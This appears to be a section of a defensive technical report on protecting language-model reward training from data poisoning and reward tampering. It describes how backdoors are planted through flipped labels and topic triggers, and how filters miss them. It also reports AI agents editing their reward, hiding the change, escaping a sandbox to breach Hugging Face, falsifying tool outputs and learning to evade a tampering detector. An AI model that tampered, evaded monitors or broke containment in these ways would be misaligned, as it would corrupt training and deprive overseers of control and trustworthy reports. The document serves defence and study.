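Comparing each annotator with the consensus requires less extra labeling when some of the work already overlaps, but an overall disagreement rate can hide a focused attack. Suppose an honest annotator disagrees with the consensus on 1,000 of 5,000 pairs, or 20%. An attacker who flips only the 50 pairs on one subject would disagree on about 1,030. Chance alone moves the total by about 28, so the increase wouldn't stand out. Within that subject, however, the attacker would disagree on about 40 of the 50 pairs, while an honest annotator would disagree on about 10. The team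 therefore has to calculate disagreement by subject, at least for subjects where a reversed preference would do serious harm.

Hidden control items are pairs with a known answer that the team mixes in with the real work. They are good at catching careless annotators and crude attackers. Someone who flips 10% of all labels has a 96% chance of failing at least one of 30 controls, although honest people fail some too. But an annotator who carries out GREAT's attack flips labels only on violent requests from angry users, and would pass every control on any other subject. The team should therefore draw many of its controls from safety-related requests, where the right preference is often clear.

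None of these checks would stop the insider in the attack by Yang and colleagues, who edits the records after the annotators have finished. To counter this, the system can sign each judgement when an annotator submits it, and the training job can reject any record whose label has changed since.

### Purchased data

In BenchDoor, the supplier is the attacker, so a valid signature on the poisoned dataset would prove only that nobody altered it after it was signed. A provenance record that names the supplier and annotator of each preference pair still lets a team later remove everything a bad supplier delivered.

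Buyers often judge a dataset by whether it improves a benchmark score. That test would have favoured the poisoned dataset in every configuration that Wu and colleagues tried. A better test is to train one reward model with the new supplier's data and another without it, then compare how the two models rank answers on each subject. An unexplained difference confined to a few subjects is worth investigating. The comparison depends on including the right subjects.

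Paraphrasing prompts before training removes some triggers. When Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase poisoned questions, no rare-word triggers survived, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of cases. Triggers based on a topic survived at least 99.6% of the time, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic.

For tasks with an automatic checker, a person should read the prompts as well as the reference answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs long instructions, which makes it easier to detect than a short trigger. A team could also screen rewarded attempts for harmful content, since correct final answers would otherwise hide it.

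### Filters can miss or misread poison

Wu and colleagues tested two filters for strange examples, one of which used the language model GPT-2 to flag inputs with unlikely wording. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two, because the poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones.

The other filter flagged examples whose answers had a high loss after two epochs (passes through the data) on the poisoned dataset. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.029 in one dataset and 0.000 in the others. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score of zero means that the filter ranked every clean example as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the filter might detect the poison. But a defender who doesn't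 know the attack would have to inspect examples with both very high and very low losses, and an attacker who expects that can design poisoned examples whose losses fall in between.

GREAT also withstood most of the six defences tested against it, which included filters for training data, repairs to the model and checks on its outputs. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of the data poisoned and no defence, the attack succeeded on 75.8% of unseen triggers. Merging the model's weights with those of other models reduced this to 53.2%, and the other five defences left it above 70%.

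Dutta and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 to audit the training data. The more they told it about the attack, the more of the poisoned data it found and the fewer false alarms it raised, but even the most detailed instructions did not fully solve the problem. In the case that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a language model failed to remove poisoned examples despite having an exact description of the attack. The results may differ because the attacks leave different traces in the text. An auditor that knows what to look for can spot an angry outburst attached to an unrelated request, but a description helps much less when every record looks innocent on its own.

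Defences that work against backdoors planted through supervised training can fail against those planted through reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues tested two backdoor defences on a 3-billion-parameter model. The defences cut the success rate of a supervised backdoor from 79% to 24% and 29%, but they cut that of a reinforcement-learning backdoor only from 69% to 61% and 57%.

### Using several reward models

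A team can train several reward models and combine their scores. It is better to train each model on data from a different supplier, because models trained on the same poisoned dataset will probably have the same fault, and their agreement will give false reassurance.

Suppose five such models compare the answers about medicines. Four score B higher by 2.2, and the fifth, trained on poisoned data, scores A higher by 20. B's average lead is −2.24, so one bad model reverses the result, but B's median lead is still 2.2. The team should use the median and investigate large disagreements.

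This arrangement protects against one dishonest supplier or a breach at one company, but not against someone who can edit all five datasets or users whose ratings enter all of them. Each model also learns from only a fifth of the data, so it may be less accurate on rare subjects. DPO has no equivalent step because it produces no separate scores to combine before the policy learns.

### Looking inside a reward model

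SAFER uses a sparse autoencoder to examine what a reward model responds to internally. The autoencoder is a second neural network that expresses the reward model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to ideas a person can recognise, such as insults or refusals to give illegal advice.

Shi and colleagues trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, and built a dictionary of 16,384 features. For each feature i, they compared its total activity in preferred answers, hᵢ⁺, with its total in rejected ones, hᵢ⁻:

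sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and the researchers kept 32. On a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human annotators more than 80% of the time.

Using these features, Shi and colleagues scored how strongly each preference pair taught safe behaviour, then tested the scores by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. Flipping just 0.5% of the dataset, or about 500 labels, reduced the smaller model's accuracy on safety comparisons from 92.3% to 83.1%. Flipping 5% reduced it to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons stayed about the same, so a team that checked only chat quality would have missed the damage. Random flips at the same rates hardly affected safety.

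The evidence for SAFER as a defence is weaker. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%, and the larger one's from 94.9% to 96.5%. These gains are modest, given that randomly flipping 0.5% of the labels happened to raise the smaller model's accuracy by almost a point. The removed pairs also came from the ordinary dataset, and the experiments did not test whether SAFER could find deliberately planted false labels.

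A low score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, either. In one example, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred answer gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses. That label is clearly right, but the pair gets a negative score on a safety feature. Deleting such pairs automatically could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals. A person should read the lowest-scoring pairs before removing any, and check whether they come disproportionately from one annotator or supplier.

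## Keeping the reward out of reach of the model being trained

The policy itself can tamper with its reward, even without any intent to, if it can run commands or edit files where its grader runs. If one attempt in a thousand happens to overwrite a test file and every test then passes, training makes that behaviour more likely, just as it would for a correct solution.

The incentive to tamper is strongest on tasks the policy can't solve legitimately. Suppose three of the policy's four attempts at such a task fail and the fourth passes by tampering with the tests. Normalisation then favours the fourth attempt as strongly as if it had found the only correct solution. On an easy task that all four attempts pass, tampering gives an attempt no advantage.

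### Changing the function and corrupting its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the reward function itself or the feedback used to train it. In input tampering, the agent gives the unchanged function false information.

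In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. In another, the values are fixed, but the agent can add fake diamonds to the reward function's input, like taping pictures to a camera lens.

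A coding agent that makes its grader pass everything is tampering with the reward function, and one that falsifies a log the grader reads is tampering with the function's input. A test file could count as part of either, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on which part of the environment the designers regard as the reward function. A team that counts only the grader's code might verify that code's hash and leave the test file writable.

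### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy changes how an agent evaluates its plans. At step k, a standard agent looks for the plan with the highest total of

R(sₜ; Θₜ)

over future steps t, where Θₜ stands for the reward function's settings at that step. It can therefore gain by changing the settings. Under current-reward optimisation, the agent maximises the total of

R(sₜ; Θₖ)

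so the settings in force now judge every future state.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. An agent that changes the diamond's value to +1 and then delivers everything would score 3 under the altered function. Under the current function, the same plan scores 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 the agent would get for delivering only the rocks. The agent no longer gains by tampering, although it still collects the wrong things.

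In the example, a user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. An agent that considers how a correction would change its later actions has a reason to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would always govern its actions has no such reason, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. The second design suits a team that expects to revise its rewards, while the first gives more protection against accidental changes.

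For the second design, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other systems can read the function and respond to it, because the agent might then change the function to appear cooperative. They also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the contents of later reward functions. The first design needs a further assumption, that the reward function reveals nothing about what will happen next. Neither design prevents input tampering. To prevent it, they discuss basing rewards on the agent's internal beliefs about the world, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

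Policy-gradient training of a language model reinforces whatever earned a high recorded reward, rather than evaluating plans this way. The nearest engineering equivalent is probably to score each attempt with a copy of the grader that the team froze before the attempt began. Editing the working copy then won't raise the recorded reward, as long as the policy can't reach the frozen copy or falsify the inputs that copy reads.

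### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) instead changes which action receives feedback. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent takes one, a supervisor rates the other, and the algorithm updates the policy using only the rated action. The supervisor's rating already accounts for long-term consequences, so the algorithm sets the discount factor γ to 0.

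Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating the system records. The agent currently chooses each half the time.

| Action | Average recorded rating, ordinary training | Average recorded rating, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With decoupling, the action carried out adds 10 half the time, whichever action the supervisor is rating. Both averages rise by 5, and fixing the bug stays ahead by 1. In general, if k is the rated action, δ(s, k) its true rating and c the amount that tampering adds, then

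E[ (δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s) ]

Here ∇log π(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely. It averages to zero over the policy's own choices, and c does not depend on k, so the tampering does not change the average update.

The result assumes that ratings are accurate and that tampering adds the same amount to a rating whichever action is rated. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, tampering would average 5 and the other action 1, so the policy would learn to tamper. An altered test suite is more likely to overwrite a score than add to it. If each act of tampering replaced the rating with 10, whichever action was rated, tampering would still average less than the other action, 5 against 5.5, but the gap would shrink towards zero as tampering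 became more common.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The system stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
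| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came with the switch to approval, and decoupling cut the remaining tampering by roughly half or slightly more. The figures are averages of two training runs. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is a far better supervisor than most teams will have.

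Decoupled approval is awkward for coding tasks because a test suite can't rate a program without running it. A judging model could rate each proposed command before the agent's machine runs it, but it would have to predict what the command will do.

### Experiments with language models

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a language model in a series of environments, each offering a more serious way to cheat. An early one rewarded agreement with the user's political views, and in a later one the model could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The study then placed the model, without training it further, in a setting where it could edit its reward in a version of its own code.

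The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt to do so in 100,000 trials, so its true rate was probably below about 0.003%. Adding harmlessness training to the curriculum made no significant difference. Retraining the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering substantially but didn't eliminate it.

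The setup was artificial, in that the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for its reasoning. Anthropic made no claim about how the models then in public use would behave. The experiment showed that the behaviour could emerge without direct training, but not how often it would. Even a rate of 0.14% would matter in a real run, because a million attempts would produce about 1,400 altered rewards, and training would reinforce the tampering that produced them.

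In November 2025, Anthropic released a study of reward hacking in production training environments. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites it as *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined the same question and found that misalignment rose clearly when a model began to hack its rewards, but not in runs that never learned to hack. This is a correlation, but the timing makes a causal link plausible. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hacking is acceptable, kept misalignment close to the level in runs without hacking. Training on synthetic documents also taught the model that hacking was acceptable but didn't give the same protection. *Conditional misalignment* argues that common interventions can hide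 emergent misalignment so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it. A model that does well on ordinary tests may therefore still be misaligned.

If these findings carry over to other models, a gap in a grader's protection could waste some training on wrong scores and also change how the model behaves on tasks the grader never scored.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows about scoring

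OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, used this access to copy the library, and earned a positive reward. The grader may have worked perfectly, since an exact copy matches the original. If so, recomputing the reward would have given the same score, so the team needed to keep the reference answer out of the agent's reach.

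Most of the cheating OpenAI found in training was simpler and involved answers on public websites or in old versions of files. Cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

The July intrusion took place during ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks agents to exploit a particular software flaw and submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves they succeeded. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

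METR's interpretation seems more convincing because the agents had already worked out how to generate valid flags. They held back because they mistakenly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the transcripts, so these flags would have passed. METR found no sign that the agents discovered a general way past the scorer in the period it studied, but it relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long transcripts and warned that it had probably missed some errors in their reading.

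Both investigations identify impossible tasks as a cause. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. This fits the arithmetic of normalised rewards, although the incident occurred in an evaluation. A team can reduce the incentive to cheat by checking every task that no attempt has solved and withdrawing any that are broken.

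The reports' findings on falsified records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs its graders see. METR found falsified tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the cases it saw were small tests. The two may be describing different records. Either way, a grader that uses a transcript should get it from a recorder outside the agent's environment rather than accept the agent's account of what happened there.

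### One coding task in two arrangements

The example of writing a date-sorting function shows where the protections belong. These protections are based mainly on engineering reasoning, not on experiments that compare them.

| Stage | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The hidden tests and the grader are in the agent's working folder | The folder contains the task and a few read-only sample tests |
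| Accounts | The agent and the grader use the same account | The grader runs as a separate process, under its own account, on another machine |
| Credentials | The environment contains a key to the scoring service | The environment contains no grader credentials |
| Finishing | The grader starts when the agent reports that it is done | The platform ends the agent's access, stops its programs and copies out the finished function |
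| Scoring | The grader loads the function into its own process | The function runs in a restricted process that receives only the test inputs |
| Reporting | The grader writes the score to a file in the working folder | The grader sends the score directly to the training platform |

Suppose the agent's function fails two of the ten hidden tests because it mishandles leap years. In the weak arrangement, the agent could read the expected answers, edit the two tests, change the score file or send its own score with the key. Any of these would raise its score from eight to ten, and reading the answers would leave every file in the grader unchanged. In the strong arrangement, the agent can do none of these things, so the function scores eight.

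Making the tests read-only stops the agent from editing them but not from copying them, so it suits only sample tests that the agent is allowed to see. The grader should keep its own copy of even those tests.

Ending the agent's access before scoring also leaves one route for tampering, because the grader has to run code that the policy wrote. If the grader loads that code into its own process, the code may be able to reach the expected answers or the score in memory. The submitted code therefore needs its own restricted process, which receives each input and returns a result. The grader then compares the result with an answer that this process can't read.

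If the pipeline discards every attempt that crashes the grader, a policy can avoid a low score by causing a crash. The platform can rerun the attempt on a fresh grader, give it zero if it crashes that one as well, and send the case to an engineer. If the grader also crashes on a known good solution, it is probably faulty, and the team should withdraw the task until someone fixes the grader.

Isolation helps much less with a judging model, because the judge has to read what the policy wrote. OpenAI lists persuading a model that gives rewards as a known form of reward hacking. When a test can determine whether an answer is correct, as it can for sorted dates, it is safer not to let a judge overrule the test.

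### When isolation fails

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. The July incident supports their view. The agents had no direct internet access, but they escaped their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked, by exploiting flaws in a shared service for installing software packages. A team assessing a sandbox therefore has to examine every service the agent can reach. OpenAI says it now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation.

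Alerts provide a second line of defence. In the strong arrangement, an agent has no legitimate reason to write to the sample tests or contact the grader's machine, so the platform can report every attempt, including failed ones. Some ordinary tools write temporary files beside the tests they run, which would trigger false alerts. The team should send those files elsewhere, because engineers soon learn to ignore alerts that are frequently false.

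Someone also has to act on the alert. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. About two weeks later, the agents breached Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's new rule, the people it alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe warning is false. OpenAI's own retrospective assessment is that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

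Subtracting reward whenever a tampering detector raises an alert can teach the model to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues tested such a penalty using a detector that had caught every episode of tampering by an agent trained without it. A new agent trained with the penalty learned to get past the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than with no detector. A team that uses penalties should therefore keep at least one detector out of the reward and use it only to decide whether to stop the run or withhold the model.

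## Detecting a tampered policy and recovering from it

If review, signatures and isolation all fail, a team may still notice the effects of tampering while the policy is training. This is difficult because honest training also changes rewards and behaviour, sometimes abruptly. Each signal a team can watch has harmless explanations as well as worrying ones:

| What to watch | Tampering it could reveal | Harmless causes that look the same |
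|---|---|---|
| Rewards, split by task type | A bonus for one subject, or a grader that passes everything on one kind of task | The policy has improved, or a supplier has delivered easier tasks |
| Distance from the reference model | A lower β, or a KL penalty with the wrong sign | A higher learning rate, a new skill or longer answers |
| Gap between the training reward and an independent grader | A corrupted grader or reward model | The policy exploits an honest flaw, or the two graders cover different tasks |
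| Jumps after a configuration change | A launch override, a swapped scoring service or a compromised library | The change worked as intended, or a restart disturbed the training algorithm's running averages |

### Rewards by task type

A change that affects one subject can be too small to notice in an overall average. Suppose each training step covers 1,000 attempts, 20 of them at questions about medicines, and rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. Someone adds 0.5 to the reward for medicine answers that omit the warnings, and 12 of the 20 answers omit them. The overall average rises by 0.006, which is less than its typical random variation. The average for medicine questions rises by 0.3, more than four times its typical random variation. The team should chart rewards before normalisation, because normalisation sets the average for every task to zero.

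A rise like this could also mean the policy has improved. To find out, the team can regularly send a few hundred stored answers to the live grader. The answers never change, so if their scores move by more than the grader's usual variation, the reward has changed. This check would miss a bonus for a feature that none of the stored answers has.

Logging each component of the reward separately also helps. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental fault that developed without a spike in any training metric. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI eventually compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, tended to favour outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets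 in the audit. The comparison worked because users and staff had already noticed the words.

### Distance from the reference model

Teams that use a KL penalty already calculate this distance, so they can monitor it without extra computation. However, it doesn't show which way the policy has moved. In the example of the two answers about medicines, both are equally likely at the start and β is 0.1. The best policy under the approved reward chooses the careful answer 98% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.60. If someone sets the safety weight to 0, the best policy chooses the careless answer 95% of the time, and its divergence is 0.50, so the preference reverses but the distance hardly changes. A chart of the whole run would reveal more, because the distance would dip towards zero as the policy passed through an even split.

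A small divergence is weak evidence that a policy is clean. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, criticises the measure for treating every deviation alike, so that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little increase in divergence. Rare triggers also barely change the average. If the triggered bonus that passed the earlier test suite affected 20 tasks in 100,000, it would change the average divergence by about 0.0001. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave several models a hidden behaviour through supervised fine-tuning. The models' average divergence on ordinary conversations stayed below 0.006, partly because the training penalised divergence.

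### An independent grader

Comparing the training reward with a separate grader is probably the most useful of these checks, because someone who corrupts one may have no access to the other. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a task with a known loophole, so it can measure cheating and real ability separately. It counts a model as reward hacking if answers that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or the share of correct answers falls below half the base model's rate. After training, it measures performance again with the loophole disabled.

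A team can check for undiscovered faults in its reward function by having different people write a second grader, storing it under different permissions and never training on its scores. Suppose this grader scores 400 attempts every 500 training steps and marks about half of them correct. Chance typically moves that share by 2.5 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points while the training reward rises would be hard to explain by chance. The team should avoid using the second grader to choose between checkpoints, because that would gradually favour policies that exploit the grader's flaws.

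A gap between the graders shows that something is wrong, but both tampering and ordinary reward hacking can produce one. Recomputing the logged rewards with the approved reward function helps to tell them apart. If the scores match, the fault lies in that function or in its inputs.

None of these charts shows what information a grader receives. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed models' reasoning to the reward function and went unnoticed across three Anthropic models. The commentary suggests that reading 100 random samples of the reward function's exact input would probably have revealed the error, if the reader knew that reasoning shouldn't be there.

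### Jumps and false alarms

Every configuration change should appear on the same charts as the rewards, so that anyone can see what changed just before a jump. The team can then start two short runs from the last checkpoint before the jump, one with the old configuration and one with the new. If both runs jump, the change is probably not responsible. If only the run with the new configuration jumps, someone should be able to explain every difference between the two configurations. An insider who introduces a change gradually would avoid the jump but might still cause the growing gap between the graders.

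A team that watches four signals for each of 25 task types has 100 charts. If it checks them every 500 steps and raises an alarm at three standard deviations from normal, chance alone would cause about five alarms in 9,000 steps. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab (2025) reduced the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but found this harder in practice because conditions drift and false alarms are a burden. A sensible first response to an alarm is to rescore the stored answers, which takes minutes and doesn't interrupt the run.

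### Why tests of the finished policy miss triggers

Once training is over, a tester has little chance of guessing a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 2,700 years. The trigger may also be ordinary context that a tester could easily overlook. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt.

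Lamerton and Roger found that narrow secret loyalties, which appear only in limited circumstances, were hard to find in black-box audits but could be detected by monitoring the training data.

Black-box audits can work better on other hidden behaviours. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An automated investigator did best overall with a black-box method, in which a helper model generated varied prompts for the target. Tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly with easier targets. This fits with Lamerton and Roger's result if many of AuditBench's behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, appear in ordinary conversation. Varied prompts would soon elicit those, but would rarely trigger a behaviour that depends on a narrow condition. Simple methods can still fail on a broader target. In 2025,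 Anthropic found that such methods did not uncover a hidden objective of pleasing reward models in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

An audit can therefore find a problem in a policy but can't show that the policy has none. To investigate further, a team needs the policy's training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, recommends tracking all training data in a tamper-proof way and suggests saving it to guide later audits. In reinforcement learning, that data should include the tasks, the policy's attempts and the rewards.

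### Removing a backdoor

The best-known result on removing backdoors comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), they showed that triggered behaviour can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The researchers had planted the behaviours themselves, so the result shows only that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor.

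Later results are mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested how further fine-tuning affected various backdoored agents. Some backdoors disappeared, some survived partly or fully, and others followed a different pattern. An agent could stop carrying out the malicious action but still recognise the trigger, so a test that counts only successful attacks may overstate how much of the backdoor is gone.

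*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor would also remove others. The study used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with several backdoors, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing backdoors that changed capitalisation had the same effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. Training on clean text alone left all the backdoors working, but the removal runs lasted only 20 steps, so this result is weak evidence about much longer clean training.

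Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's unknown ones too. They found that removal carried over from one backdoor to another when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. But measuring that similarity requires inputs that contain the trigger, so a defender can't check whether the method will work on an unknown trigger. Their backdoors also came from training on text. Guo and colleagues found that two defences worked much less well on a backdoor planted through reinforcement learning, which gives reason to doubt that the method would work unchanged on such backdoors.

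### Learning from rewards that may be poisoned

Another approach is to train in a way that limits the damage from a poisoned reward. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker solves the optimisation problem described earlier. The learner can then work backwards to the original rewards that would have led to the ones it received. It chooses the policy that does best in the worst of these cases:

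maximise over π the minimum over R of ρ(π, R)

subject to R̂ = Attack(R, π†, ε)

R̂ is the poisoned reward function, R is a candidate for the original, and ρ(π, R) is the score of policy π under R, a scaled version of its discounted return. The target policy π† is the best policy under R̂, so the learner can calculate it. Attack(R, π†, ε) is the reward function closest to R under which π† scores at least ε higher than every other policy. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the learner doesn't know ε, it considers every value up to a chosen limit, ε_D.

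In the medicines example, the true reward is 1.10 for the careless answer A and 1.50 for the careful answer B. The earlier attack, with a margin of 0.1, raises A's reward by 0.25 and lowers B's by 0.25, so the learner receives 1.35 for A and 1.25 for B. Without a defence, it always chooses A and gets a true reward of 1.10.

The defence considers every original of the form 1.35 − α for A and 1.25 + α for B, where α is zero or more. If p is the probability of choosing B, the true score is

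1.35 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1)

When p is below 0.5, a large enough α can make this score arbitrarily low. When p is 0.5 or more, the worst case is α = 0, and the score then falls as p rises. The best choice is therefore p = 0.5, which earns 1.30 whatever α was. This is more than the learner would earn with no defence, but less than the 1.50 it could earn if it knew the true rewards.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards:

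ρ(π_D, R̄) ≥ ρ(π_D, R̂)

Here π_D is the defended policy and R̄ is the true reward function. In the example, both sides equal 1.30. The theorem gives the learner a minimum it can calculate from the rewards it has. It doesn't guarantee that π_D will beat the attacker's policy, and without a further condition, π_D does worse under some true reward functions.

The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, known rules for how actions lead to new states, and policies that all keep returning to every state. It also requires ε_D to be at least as large as the attacker's margin, because otherwise the defence returns the attacker's policy. If ε_D is too large, the learner may treat untampered rewards as tampered. For example, if 1.35 and 1.25 had been the true rewards, choosing each answer half the time would have lowered the score from 1.35 to 1.30 for no benefit.

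In a simulated chain of four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The figure's caption reverses the true and poisoned scores for the attacker's policy, but it calls the defended policy's 0.03 a significant improvement, which makes sense only if the true score was −0.42.) The other tests used environments with 9 and 18 states. Banihashem and colleagues left learners that use function approximation, such as neural networks, for future work, so their paper provides no evidence about large models.

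Two of the assumptions look especially doubtful for language models. An insider who sets the safety weight to 0 alters far more rewards than necessary, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The defence also identifies suspicious actions by looking for gaps that equal the attacker's margin. Random noise added after the attack made those gaps harder to find in the simulations, and judging models and reward models often give noisy scores. A team that has kept its approved reward function can more simply restore it and repeat the affected training.

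### Stopping the run and going back

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. At step 6,200, someone swaps the reward model behind a remote scoring service. The team discovers the swap at step 9,000, after the independent grader's scores have fallen well behind the training reward.

The person on call pauses the run but leaves the machines on, because shutting them down would erase evidence held only in memory. They also stop old checkpoints from being deleted automatically. A job that keeps only the latest five checkpoints would already have deleted all those from before step 7,000.

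The team then copies the logs, settings and scoring service's files to storage that no suspect can edit, and records a hash of each. Next, it revokes write access for every person, program and key that could have changed the service. If a suspect can still delete the logs, the team should revoke access first. Nobody yet knows whether the swap was malicious or a mistake, so suspending the whole group's access is fairer than singling out one person.

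The team finds the first affected step by recomputing the logged rewards with the approved reward model. The scores match until step 6,200 and differ from then on. The last trusted checkpoint is therefore the one from step 6,000, if its hash matches the one recorded when the platform saved it. The six checkpoints from steps 6,500 to 9,000 contain the effects of the swap.

Returning to step 6,000 means repeating 3,000 steps, of which 2,800 used the wrong reward model and 200 were sound. At two minutes a step, this takes 100 hours. The team must also restore the training algorithm's running averages from the checkpoint. It should generate new attempts, because those logged after step 6,200 came from an affected policy.

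Restoring the reward model and continuing from step 9,000 would be cheaper, but it could leave the effects of the tampering in the policy. In Xu and Singh's simulations, the learner mostly kept following the attacker's policy after the tampering stopped, and tests of the finished model can't confirm that nothing remains. Detecting the tampering earlier is a better way to save money. If the team had replayed a sample of rewards at every checkpoint, it would have found the swap at step 6,500 and repeated only 500 steps.

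### If nobody knows when the change happened

If the scoring service kept no history but the job logged its answers and rewards, the team can rescore a sample of answers from the middle of the run, then look earlier if the scores differ from the logged rewards and later if they match. A run of 9,000 steps has 18 intervals between checkpoints, so five samples are enough to find the interval in which the tampering began.

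This search assumes that the tampering continued once it started, and that every sample is large enough to reveal it. If someone altered only 0.1% of rewards, a sample of 3,000 would miss the change 5% of the time. Over five samples, the chance of at least one miss could reach 23%, and a miss would lead the team to trust a tampered checkpoint. Samples of 4,600 rewards reduce that chance to about 5%. If the attacker might have switched the tampering on and off, the team has to check every interval.

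Without usable logs, the team has to fall back on whatever it can establish in other ways:

| What the team can establish | Checkpoint to return to | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The change happened at step 6,200 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| An audit cleared all rewards up to step 4,300, and nobody checked later ones | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| The reward model was correct at launch, and nobody checked it again | 0 | 9,000 |
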